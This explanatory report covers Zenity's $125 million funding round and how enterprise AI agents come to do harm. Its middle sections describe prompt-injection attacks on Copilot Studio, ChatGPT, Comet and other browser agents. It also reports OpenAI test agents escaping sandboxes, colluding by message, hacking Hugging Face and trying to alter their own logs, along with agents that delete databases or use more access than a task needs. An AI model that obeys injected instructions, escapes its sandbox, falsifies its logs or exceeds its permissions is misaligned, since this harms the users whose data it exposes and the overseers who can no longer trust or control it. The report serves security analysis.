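# Zenity's $125 million funding round and the control of enterprise AI agents

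## The company, the round and the terms a reader needs

Zenity is an Israeli cybersecurity company. Its software monitors and restricts AI agents, the programs that large companies have begun to use for work such as answering customers, writing code and updating records. On 3 August 2026 Zenity (2026) announced that it had raised $125 million in a Series C, a private company's third main round of venture funding. Norwest, an American venture capital firm, led the round. Four other funds joined for the first time: Qumra Capital, SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Hitachi Ventures and LG Technology Ventures. Existing shareholders Vertex Ventures, Third Point Ventures, DTCP and Intel Capital also took part.

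Norwest led the round, and SoftBank, Hitachi and LG joined through investment funds. The lead investor in a venture round usually negotiates the price and main terms, and the others then accept or decline them. The Asian investors got much of the attention, and *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round to police AI* (Gordon, 2026) named them before Norwest in its headline. Zenity did not publish how much any investor paid.

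Four months later F5, an American maker of networking and security software, agreed to buy the whole company for about $700 million.

### What an agent does, and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using other software. The model itself only produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions.

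For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The program passes this message to the model, together with the shop's standing instructions and a list of the available software. The model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. The program looks it up and returns the result to the model as more text: the order is nine days old and the customer paid by card. The model then requests the shop's refund policy, which covers damaged goods for thirty days. Its last three requests are to return $60 to the card through the payment system, email the customer a confirmation, and close the case.

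Each of these five requests is a tool call, in which an agent asks other software to do something, such as read a file, send an email or change a record. The first two only retrieve information, while the last three change something outside the conversation, and the shop cannot easily take back the payment or the email.

The model picks each step after receiving the result of the one before, so no programmer wrote this sequence in advance. It may pick different steps if the same complaint arrives tomorrow. Otto (2026) points out in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* that agents also often act with an employee's authority. In the shop's case, the payment system receives a valid login and a well-formed request, just as it would from a member of staff.

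Suppose the complaint comes with a PDF that contains, in white type on a white page, an instruction to look up the last fifty orders and email the names and addresses to a specified account. The shop's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of the PDF all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry the shop's authority. If the agent obeys the hidden line, the shop has suffered a prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or document, as if its user had given them. NIST, the American standards body, calls attacks of this kind "agent hijacking" and considers many current agents vulnerable to them.

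The white line can do damage only because the agent can read fifty strangers' orders and write to any address. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. Under that rule, the refund agent could open only the disputed order, refund no more than the purchase price to the card used to pay, and email only the customer who complained. Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, gives a simpler example of excess access, in which an agent can modify a database it only needs to read.

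Narrow access limits the damage without removing the problem. A hidden instruction could still get the agent to refund a kettle that arrived in perfect order, because the agent has permission to issue refunds. Otto quotes a post about the purchase by Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer: "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action." Anand was promoting the deal, but the refund example supports his point. Zenity sells software that looks for agents with more access than they need and tries to recognise wrong actions among the permitted ones.

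### From low-code applications to agents

Ben Kliger, the chief executive, and Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer, founded Zenity in 2021. Both had served in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, and then worked on cloud security at Microsoft, according to Calcalist's *Zenity comes out of stealth with $5 million Seed round* (2021).

Their first product dealt with applications built using low-code and no-code tools, such as Microsoft's Power Platform, which let office workers assemble small applications with little or no programming. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity raises $5M in seed funding to bring security and governance* (2021) described these tools as a fast-growing way for business staff to build what their jobs required. Someone in accounts might connect a mailbox to a spreadsheet to copy invoices automatically, without the security department ever knowing.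 Zenity scanned such applications for risky third-party components, data leaks and breaches of company policy. VentureBeat reported that the company had 15 employees at the time.

Zenity gradually added generative AI to its description of itself. In its Series A announcement, Zenity (2023) still presented itself as a platform for securing low-code development and described AI as making the existing problem worse. When it announced its $38 million Series B in October 2024, following an investment by M12, Microsoft's venture arm, Zenity (2024) called itself "the leader in securing agentic AI". Further down the same release, however, the standard company description was still that of an "agent-less" security platform for copilots and low-code development. "Agent-less" is used there in the older sense that customers do not have to install a monitoring program on their machines. Zenity also counted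 agents together with apps and automations, and put the total at nearly 80,000 in the average large enterprise.

By April 2026 the company described its product as the first security and governance platform "purpose-built for AI agents". Kliger has since told the founding story in matching terms, writing in his post on the Series C that Zenity set out to secure a world in which AI would let millions of people automate their work. But Calcalist's report of the 2021 launch does not mention AI.

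Zenity's business has changed less than the new label suggests, though. In both periods, customers worried about software that people outside the IT department had built, that reached company data, and that no security specialist had reviewed. Microsoft and Salesforce, whose low-code tools Zenity scanned in 2021, now sell kits for building agents, and Zenity covers those too. The product's functions have changed more. In 2023 and 2024, Zenity wrote mostly about scanning applications, ranking their weaknesses and setting policies. In 2026, it also claimed to intervene while an agent is working and stop an action before it happens.

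| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investors | What Zenity offered to secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | November 2021 | $5 million | Vertex Ventures, UpWest | Low-code and no-code applications |
| Series A | September 2023 | $16.5 million | Intel Capital | Low-code and no-code applications |
| Series B | October 2024 | $38 million | Third Point Ventures, DTCP | AI agents, copilots and low-code applications |
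| Series C | August 2026 | $125 million | Norwest | AI agents |

### The terms of the round

The four rounds add up to $184.5 million, which agrees with the total of about $185 million in Calcalist's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C as AI agent security startup accelerates*. Roughly two-thirds of that money came from the last round.

Calcalist reported that the $125 million round included a secondary component of around $10 million, in which some employees and founders sold their own shares to the investors and kept the proceeds. That leaves about $115 million of new capital for the company.

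Zenity said it would spend the money on developing its platform, enlarging its research team, Zenity Labs, and expanding abroad, particularly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. It did not say how much would go to each. In August it had more than 230 employees, about 150 of them in Israel. By December it had 260, according to Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026). Research and development is in Tel Aviv, while sales, marketing and operations are in New York, which is why some reports call Zenity an Israeli company and others a New York one.

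Kliger declined to tell Gordon the post-money valuation, which is the value of a company immediately after a new investment, or to discuss profitability or a possible stock market listing. A valuation became public only with the sale to F5. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that Zenity had raised the August money at a valuation of $500 million. Deutscher, citing Calcalist's English-language site, reported that F5's $700 million was $200 million above the last valuation, which implies the same figure. Neither report makes clear whether the $500 million includes the new investment. If it does, the participants in the round bought about a quarter of the company, and if it does not, about a fifth.

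Globes also reported that Zenity's largest shareholder was Vertex Ventures, with about 15%. Vertex had invested in 2021, when the company was worth $15 million. Intel Capital was second with 12–13%, so neither Norwest nor any of the Asian funds can have owned more than about an eighth of Zenity. The two founders had 10% each. Qumra was a new investor, but Yoni Geifman, who had led Intel Capital's investment in Zenity, had since moved to Qumra and invested again.

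### Revenue and customers

Several sources confirm the round's size, date and investors, and Intel Capital, one of those investors, published the announcement. The figures about Zenity's business come from the company. Zenity said its revenue had tripled in each of the past two years and was on track to triple again in 2026. Kliger told Calcalist that annual revenue was already "tens of millions of dollars". As a private company, Zenity doesn't have to publish accounts, and it published none with these statements.

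There is some support for them. When DTCP invested in 2024, Dean Shahar, who heads the firm's Israeli office, spoke of growth of more than three times a year, but as an investor he had an interest in presenting the company well. F5's forecast is more useful. Deutscher reports that F5 expects Zenity to contribute $20 million to its revenue in the 2027 financial year, which ends in September. F5 plans to complete the purchase between January and March, so the $20 million covers six to nine months. At that pace, a full year would bring in $27 million to $40 million, which fits the lower end of "tens of millions". This is still a buyer's forecast, and it doesn't show how fast Zenity grew in earlier years.

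Revenue is also easier to triple from a low start. Three triplings multiply it by 27, so a company that reaches $30 million after tripling its revenue three years in a row began with about $1.1 million. The Next Web's *The danger isn't the AI model* also cautions that the growth figures, though steep, "come off a young base".

Zenity is vaguer about its customers, saying that most are "Fortune 500, Global 2000 and other leading global organizations". The Fortune 500 lists the largest American companies by revenue and the Global 2000 lists large public companies worldwide, so membership of either is easy to check, but "other leading global organizations" could include almost anyone. Zenity gave neither the number of its customers nor the share that comes from the two lists. It said its longest-standing customers include many Fortune 50 companies, but didn't name them. The one customer it named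 was SoftBank Corp., the Japanese telecoms business, which belongs to the same group as one of the new investors.

### Gartner's "company to beat"

When Zenity announced the round, it cited one outside judgement, that Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, had called it the company to beat in AI agent governance. Calcalist and The Next Web repeated the claim. "Company to Beat" is the title of a Gartner series. In December 2025, Gartner (2025) named a company to beat in each of nearly 30 AI markets, which it calls races. *Company to Beat Insights*, Gartner's overview of the series, now covers more than 40.

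Gartner's analysts choose the front-runner in a market using at least six criteria: technical capabilities, customer implementations, potential customer base, business model, key partnerships and the surrounding ecosystem. They draw on conversations with buyers and suppliers, public data and Gartner's own data before agreeing on an opinion. Four or five of the six criteria concern a company's commercial position. Gartner did not describe any test in which analysts attack the competing products and count how many attacks succeed. The front-runner can also change as a market develops.

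Gartner's report on Zenity is dated 17 April 2026. Only Gartner's subscribers can read it in full, so the public knows it mainly through the passages Zenity chose to quote. In its release of 23 April, Zenity (2026) cited three reasons for first place: an architecture designed around agents, "intent-aware detection", and the continued interest of buyers. In another quoted passage, which is less flattering than Zenity may have intended, Gartner's analysts wrote that the company's research and its work on industry standards strengthen its position by "creating the market demand which they can address with their offering". Zenity sells protection against the dangers it publishes. That is a reason to look for confirmation from people with nothing to sell, though it does not make the dangers false.

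Gartner treats "AI agent governance" and "AI security platforms" as separate races, although its definition of a security platform includes products that protect AI agents. Palo Alto Networks, a far larger security company, holds the "company to beat" title for security platforms, and announced that it had kept the title in a Gartner report of 17 June 2026. Mark Wah, a Gartner analyst, helped write both reports. A buyer looking for protection against misbehaving agents could therefore have found two different companies with that title within two months.

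Zenity reproduced Gartner's standard disclaimer at the foot of its announcements. In it, Gartner states that it does not endorse any supplier or advise buyers to choose only those with the highest ratings. It describes its publications as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact, and it gives no warranty of any kind. The title is therefore evidence only that informed analysts thought well of Zenity's position in a young market in April 2026.

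### The argument behind the investment

Zenity told its investors that AI security has so far concentrated on the model, for instance by testing how easily someone can provoke it into harmful answers, or on the prompt, by screening what users type. The company argued that businesses face a greater risk from what agents do once they have access to company systems. The Next Web writes that a chatbot answers a question while an agent takes actions, which "turns a content problem into a control problem".

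The refund agent shows why this is plausible. An attacker can word the hidden line in the PDF in countless ways, in any language, and a text filter has to recognise all of them. The harmful actions vary much less, because the agent has to request fifty orders that have nothing to do with a cracked kettle and then email a stranger. A monitor placed at the tool calls could look for those two actions, however the attacker phrased the instruction. It might also catch harm that involves no attacker, such as when an agent with too much access misreads the refund policy and pays every customer twice.

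The monitor needs some description of an agent's intended purpose to catch such requests. Zenity calls this purpose "intent", and its software compares each of the agent's actions against it. The company claims that the software can use this comparison to allow, change or block an action before it takes effect.

Models and actions are harder to separate than the sales pitch suggests. Prompt injection works because models do not reliably separate instructions from data, and a model that resisted it better would leave the monitor less to do. The model's ability matters too. In the days before the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a benchmark. Kliger told Gordon that this was "an industry-defining moment" and a reason to pay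 more attention to what agents can do. The models did cause harm through their actions, but they got out by finding a vulnerability themselves, which a weaker model might well have failed to do.

Government agencies with no product to sell share at least Zenity's general premise. Three months before the round, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. In its notice of that guidance, CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, warned that the autonomy of these systems and their connections to one another bring new risks. The risks it listed include privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than its owner intended, and gaps in accountability for what an agent has done.

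## How a company's agent comes to do harm

A company's agent can do harm because an outsider hijacks it, because it has more access than its task needs, or because it pursues its assigned goal by means nobody approved. These causes can combine. For example, a hijacker can take more from an agent that has unneeded access.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a common classification of such failures, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It lists hijacking as "Agent Goal Hijack", and excess access belongs mainly under "Identity and Privilege Abuse". Using unapproved means can fall under "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" or, in severe cases, "Rogue Agents". Otto reports that Zenity Labs co-leads the list, so it is not independent of Zenity.

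### Hijacking by an outsider

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection through an email, a calendar invitation or a web page that the agent will read, without needing a password or prior access to the company's network.

Ordinary security products look for signs of a break-in, such as a login from an unusual place or a known malicious file. Like the refund agent, a hijacked agent uses a valid login and the permissions the company gave it, so it shows neither sign.

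Zenity Labs has demonstrated this many times. One well-documented case involves Copilot Studio, Microsoft's kit for building agents. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the team built a simplified copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made and Microsoft had shown in a video. The researchers connected the copy to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records, and sent it emails. The copy replied with the full contents of an internal file, only about ten rows, and, after a further email, with dozens of customer records, as many as fitted into one message. No employee had clicked on or approved anything. The researchers did not attack McKinsey's own agent.

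Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated it critical and paid Zenity $8,000. So the maker of the affected product considered the problem serious, not only a company that sells protection. Microsoft did not explain the fix in detail. Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a filter for injected instructions, which stopped the original emails but might miss others with different wording.

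*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), published by the independent practitioners at Office 365 for IT Pros, called the findings "sobering reading" while acknowledging an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped.

Zenity called a group of such attacks AgentFlayer. Zenity Labs (2025) announced at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, that it had also compromised ChatGPT, Salesforce's Einstein assistant and the coding tool Cursor. A manipulated document caused ChatGPT to leak data from connected storage services such as Google Drive.

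Zenity calls these attacks "zero-click", meaning the victim does not have to open a link or approve a step. The term can mislead, because the victim sometimes still has to start the task. In the ChatGPT attack, for instance, someone had to upload the document.

Zenity's researchers used a calendar invitation to attack Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, which contains an agent that can operate websites for its user. In September 2025 Perplexity had announced a partnership with 1Password, whose software stores passwords in an encrypted vault. The researchers hid instructions in the invitation. When the user asked Comet to deal with it, the agent opened the user's vault in the background, read a stored password and sent it to the researchers. In a second version, it changed the vault's own password and sent them everything an attacker would need to take over the account.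 Comet then told the user that it had completed the task.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains why 1Password's defences did not help. They are meant to keep out anyone without the password and a second secret key. But the 1Password browser extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours and sign the user in automatically, so Comet already had access.

Perplexity and 1Password both responded, in different ways:

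- Perplexity improved its detection of injected instructions and made the agent ask for confirmation more often. It also let users bar the agent from chosen websites.
- A related attack had used Comet to steal files from the user's computer. Perplexity blocked access to local files in the browser's code, so that the decision no longer depended on the language model. Zenity found a way around the block, and Perplexity released a second fix in February 2026.
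- 1Password published an advisory and added settings that switch off automatic sign-in and require confirmation before the extension fills in a password.

The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that users themselves had to turn on 1Password's new settings and Comet's website blocking, so anyone who did nothing remained exposed. A second login factor would have prevented the account takeover, but not the theft of individual passwords.

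According to Zenity, 1Password traced the root cause to Perplexity's browser. Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, went further: "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." That view suits Zenity, which sells an additional layer of protection that customers would need less if browser makers could fix the problem themselves. Perplexity's block on local files shows that a browser maker can close at least some routes. But the block doesn't stop hidden text from influencing the agent, and Bargury has a good case that this weakness is inherent.

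Zenity presented a broader set of browser attacks on 5 August 2026, two days after announcing its funding round. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists the targets as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. In one demonstration, an email led Claude to share the user's Google Drive with the attacker. In another, Atlas sent phishing messages through the victim's WhatsApp account. Some browser makers issued fixes, while others argued their products were working as intended.

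In all these demonstrations, the company selling the remedy chose the targets and settings and could keep trying until an attack worked. The results show that the attacks were possible, but not how often criminals attempt them or succeed.

Suppliers and researchers can also disagree about how serious a flaw is. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* describes a flaw that Varonis, another security company, rated critical in June 2026. Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click a link. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high.

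One of Zenity's reports describes a real attack. Zenity (2026) found that criminals had copied legitimate "skills", packages of instructions that people add to their agents, and offered the copies in a registry run by the software company Vercel. The copies behaved normally until the criminals added instructions to collect passwords and access keys from developers' machines. Vercel and the code-sharing site GitHub removed the listings within hours of hearing from Zenity. By then the affected family of skills had well over a million installations, but that is not a count of victims, and some installations may predate the malicious change.

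### More access than the task needs

An agent can be given more access than it needs through an ordinary setting, without any attacker being involved. An employee who connects an agent to a database to look up delivery addresses may also let it delete records, and if the agent works well, nobody checks the setting again. Security software is unlikely to flag this, because the company granted the access itself. The damage comes later, when someone hijacks the agent or it misunderstands a request, and it uses the extra permissions.

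Zenity's copy of the McKinsey agent also had this weakness. It used customer data to fill in missing details before forwarding requests to the right employee. That job does not require sending batches of customer records to an outside address. The agent also acted on email from any sender, which Zenity advises against.

Tenable, which also sells security for AI agents, ran a similar test on a travel agent built in Copilot Studio. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports that simple typed instructions made the agent reveal credit card details and book a trip for $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the result partly to overly broad permissions. A booking agent may need to change a customer's travel dates, but it doesn't need to let the customer set the price or see other people's card numbers.

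Excess access can also make an agent's own mistakes far more damaging. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and entire databases without permission. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, records these reports, but its machine-written summary does not establish what each developer had asked the model to do. Whatever the instructions were, the model could delete a database only if its account allowed that, and with narrower access the same mistake would have produced an error message.

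### Approved goals and unapproved means

An agent can also do harm while working on a legitimate task from an authorised person. When the permitted methods fail or work too slowly, it tries others. A filter for hidden instructions doesn't help here, because the original request contains none. Access limits help only as long as they hold, and a capable agent may look for gaps in them. This happened on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026.

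OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had solved. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no direct internet connection. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

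OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents on separate tasks found a way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 10 and 13 July. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

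Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

#### What the agents were after

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been trying to get the benchmark's solutions. Press coverage of Zenity's funding round repeated this explanation. The reports published on 26 August changed it considerably.

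METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce an accepted answer without solving the task as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. They also tried to alter the logs of their own actions. OpenAI also later reported that most of the agents already had the answers, and that they expected the scorer to check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' results.

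This matters to any company that plans to supervise agents through their logs, because these agents worked on falsifying the record of what they had done. An agent that is only trying to get an answer may leave a clear record.

Some of the agents read the messages, described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning and stopped. Another had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but then treated a second agent's message, "GO", as permission. The second agent had no authority to give permission, so this resembles a prompt injection in which another agent takes the outsider's place.

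#### How the companies investigated it

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company closed the entry points, replaced the affected credentials and informed law enforcement, without knowing whose agents were responsible. It found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with the models its users download.

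Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial AI models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it traced the attack to its own agents. It announced this the next day and hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to help check its findings.

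METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the preceding weeks. Those weeks matter because an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand why the messages mattered, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

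OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to early signals. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the incident as proof that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety.

#### Would Zenity's product have helped?

The lesson Kliger drew from the incident when he spoke to Gordon is fair as a general point, but it is much less clear that a product like Zenity's would have changed the outcome.

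In its funding announcement, Zenity said it covers systems including workplace assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, coding agents such as Claude and Codex, and custom agents on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. It did not list an AI developer's internal tests of unreleased models. It also isn't obvious how the product could have protected Hugging Face, since the agents belonged to someone else. Hugging Face needed to detect an intruder, which its existing system did.

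If OpenAI had installed such a product, it would have had to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones by their target, because the agents' assigned task was to break into software. A rule against contacting outside systems would have made that distinction, but the sandbox already enforced such a rule, and the agents got around it through previously unknown flaws.

Monitoring might still have stopped them. OpenAI reported that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI made this assessment itself, after using what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring. Its monitors also read the models' written reasoning, which an outside supplier may not be able to see.

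The difference between a test and normal use also matters to Zenity's customers. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. A bank that buys a customer service agent would normally get safeguards that OpenAI left out of this test. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems, according to Axios, but this too happened during tests before release. The deletions that GPT-5.6 users reported are closer to what an ordinary company might experience.

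### How often it happens

The public evidence on how often agents cause harm is weak. OpenAI has published more than most, but its figures are hard to interpret. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework in September. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two of the latest cases critical and had taken months to discover or disclose them.

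OpenAI published nineteen cases that it had found, but not the number of tasks its agents had performed. It left out at least one incident it knew about, in which its agents took over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says the company didn't disclose the incident because it considered it similar to others it had already shared. The public learned of it from outside researchers and Reuters.

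METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a wider list that includes two cases companies shared anonymously and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR grades each case in four steps, according to how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people. It relies mostly on public reports and warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

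Other databases can exaggerate the problem. The OECD's monitor has an entry, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), for the browser attacks that Zenity presented in August. The entry's machine-written summary describes "significant harm to users' privacy and property", but the attacks were researchers' demonstrations. Anyone who counts the entries would therefore include a supplier's research among the harm to real users.

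Calculating a useful failure rate requires the number of tasks as well as the number of failures, and OpenAI has both for its internal coding agents. AiNews reports that a monitoring system based on GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of the agents' runs. The most common problems were getting around restrictions, being deceptive and concealing uncertainty, each of which affected less than 1% of the traffic. The system found no cases of sabotage or scheming in real use.

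"Less than 1%" could mean very few failures or very many, since 1% of ten million runs would be 100,000. The figure also covers only what the monitor recognised, among software developers at a company that builds the models. A retailer whose agents read email from strangers has different risks, and the figure does not measure how often outsiders will try to hijack those agents.

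## Finding the agents and mapping what they can reach

Zenity's software cannot restrict an agent that nobody knows about, so it first makes an inventory of a company's agents. Many companies seem to need one. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

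Zenity paid for a similar survey of 445 professionals in late 2025. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 54% of respondents reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range includes companies with a single unsanctioned agent as well as those with dozens, so the figure doesn't show how many have a serious problem.

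### Where the records come from

Most business platforms keep a list of the agents that people build on them. An administrator can let other software read this list through an API, an interface between programs. Zenity (2025) connected to ChatGPT Enterprise through an API that OpenAI provides for compliance checks. CrowdStrike uses the same API to show the purpose, creation date, tools and permitted users of each custom GPT, an assistant that an employee set up inside ChatGPT. Zenity's *Every SaaS Platform Is Becoming an Agent* describes similar inventories for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce.

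This method requires no software on employees' machines, but it covers only the company's own accounts. If someone in customer service pastes complaints into a personal ChatGPT account, the company's list won't show it.

Developers also build agents on cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and a scan of the company's cloud account can find those. Salesforce sells scanners that find these agents and register them alongside a customer's Agentforce agents. But an agent can also be a short script that sends text to a model and acts on the reply, and a scan may list it as another program. In the Token Security survey, internal automation and scripting was the most common place for unknown agents to turn up, named by 51%.

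Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor run on developers' own machines. Zenity's *Secure the Coding and Personal Agents Already Running on Your Endpoints* says the company collects records through hooks, which are points where an agent's maker lets other software run. One example is a small plugin in Cursor's public marketplace. Cursor's *Zenity* says the plugin runs at the start of each session and reports the machine's MCP servers, after removing any secrets. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. The plugin covers only Cursor, so other coding agents need their own hooks, and Zenity still cannot see a developer's private laptop.

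Finding AI used in browsers requires separate tools. *AI Discovery Connectors*, documentation from another supplier, Akto, states that the company's software for employees' machines does not cover AI used in a browser. Akto covers browsers with extensions for Chrome, Firefox and Safari.

Login records fill some of the gaps. Okta, which manages logins for companies, adds a list of OAuth grants, the permissions an employee gives by clicking "allow" when an outside service asks to use their mailbox or files. The list can reveal an agent on a platform the company never connected, but not an agent that uses a key pasted into its code. Zenity's *The Right Identity and Privileges Don’t Guarantee the Right Behavior* also points out this gap.

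Zenity combines data from its sources into one profile per agent and maps how the agents connect. Zenity's *Observability for Agents Everywhere* calls this "complete agent discovery" but gives no figure for how many agents the software misses.

### Checking one agent

Posture management means checking how agents are configured and what they can reach, before anything goes wrong. For example, a retailer might use an agent to answer emails asking where an order is. The agent reads the support mailbox, looks up the order in a database and sends a reply. A database administrator built it and connected it with her own login. The agent only needs to read orders, but her login also lets it change them.

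The software first lists the agent's owner, instructions, tools, data and credentials. Zenity's *Secure AI Agents Before They Run* adds the agent's memory, since an agent may carry information from one conversation into another. The support agent looks harmless on this list because its instructions mention only deliveries and the list doesn't show what its database login allows.

The next step is to work out an agent's effective permissions, which are everything it can do, including through borrowed access. An agent that acts for a signed-in employee can usually do only what both its own settings and the employee's account allow. An agent that runs on its builder's login has the builder's access, no matter who is messaging it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent can alternate between working independently and acting for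 a user, so its effective permissions may change from task to task.

Some products start from the data instead. Riley (2026), in *Sentra raises $150M to control what AI agents can reach*, describes a map of which people, accounts and agents can reach each dataset, including through inherited permissions. With either approach, the software has to assess the combined reach of an agent's tools. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that access to email, files, support tickets and code may look low-risk when each system is reviewed separately, but the combination allows actions that nobody approved as a whole.

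The software then compares these permissions with the agent's task. The support agent needs to read orders, read the mailbox and send replies. It doesn't need to change orders, so that permission is unnecessary. The comparison works only if someone has specified what the agent is for. Microsoft recommends recording a purpose and a named owner for each agent, but in the survey Zenity paid for, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

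The last step is to rank the permissions by risk. The support agent's write access belongs near the top because the agent reads email from strangers, any of whom might try to misuse it. The same permission would matter less in an agent that reads only internal stock reports. Giving the support agent a separate read-only login fixes the problem without removing any function the retailer wanted. If the retailer later wants the agent to correct delivery addresses, it can add a tool that changes only the address and requires an employee to approve each change.

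#### Whether agents use what they don't need

Excess permissions are a bigger problem because agents sometimes use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models that could choose between a more powerful tool and a weaker one that was enough for the task. Six of them chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. Many agents also switched quickly to more powerful tools after a weaker one failed.

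Labelling each tool with how much power it carries helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that these labels cut the larger models' premature use of powerful tools by half to two-thirds. In most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed. The paper concluded that companies still have to enforce the limits.

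Agents can also read too much. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models access to private data in eight fields, and all seven retrieved significantly more than the request authorised. Removing the support agent's write access would not prevent this, because the agent could still read every customer's orders.

Surveys suggest that excess access is common, though they measure opinion. In the one Zenity paid for, 53% of respondents said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8% said this never happened. In the same announcement, Kliger called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone who did not answer "never", including people who may not have known.

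### Dangerous combinations

Without write access, the support agent has only the permissions its task requires. It is still dangerous because of how those permissions combine.

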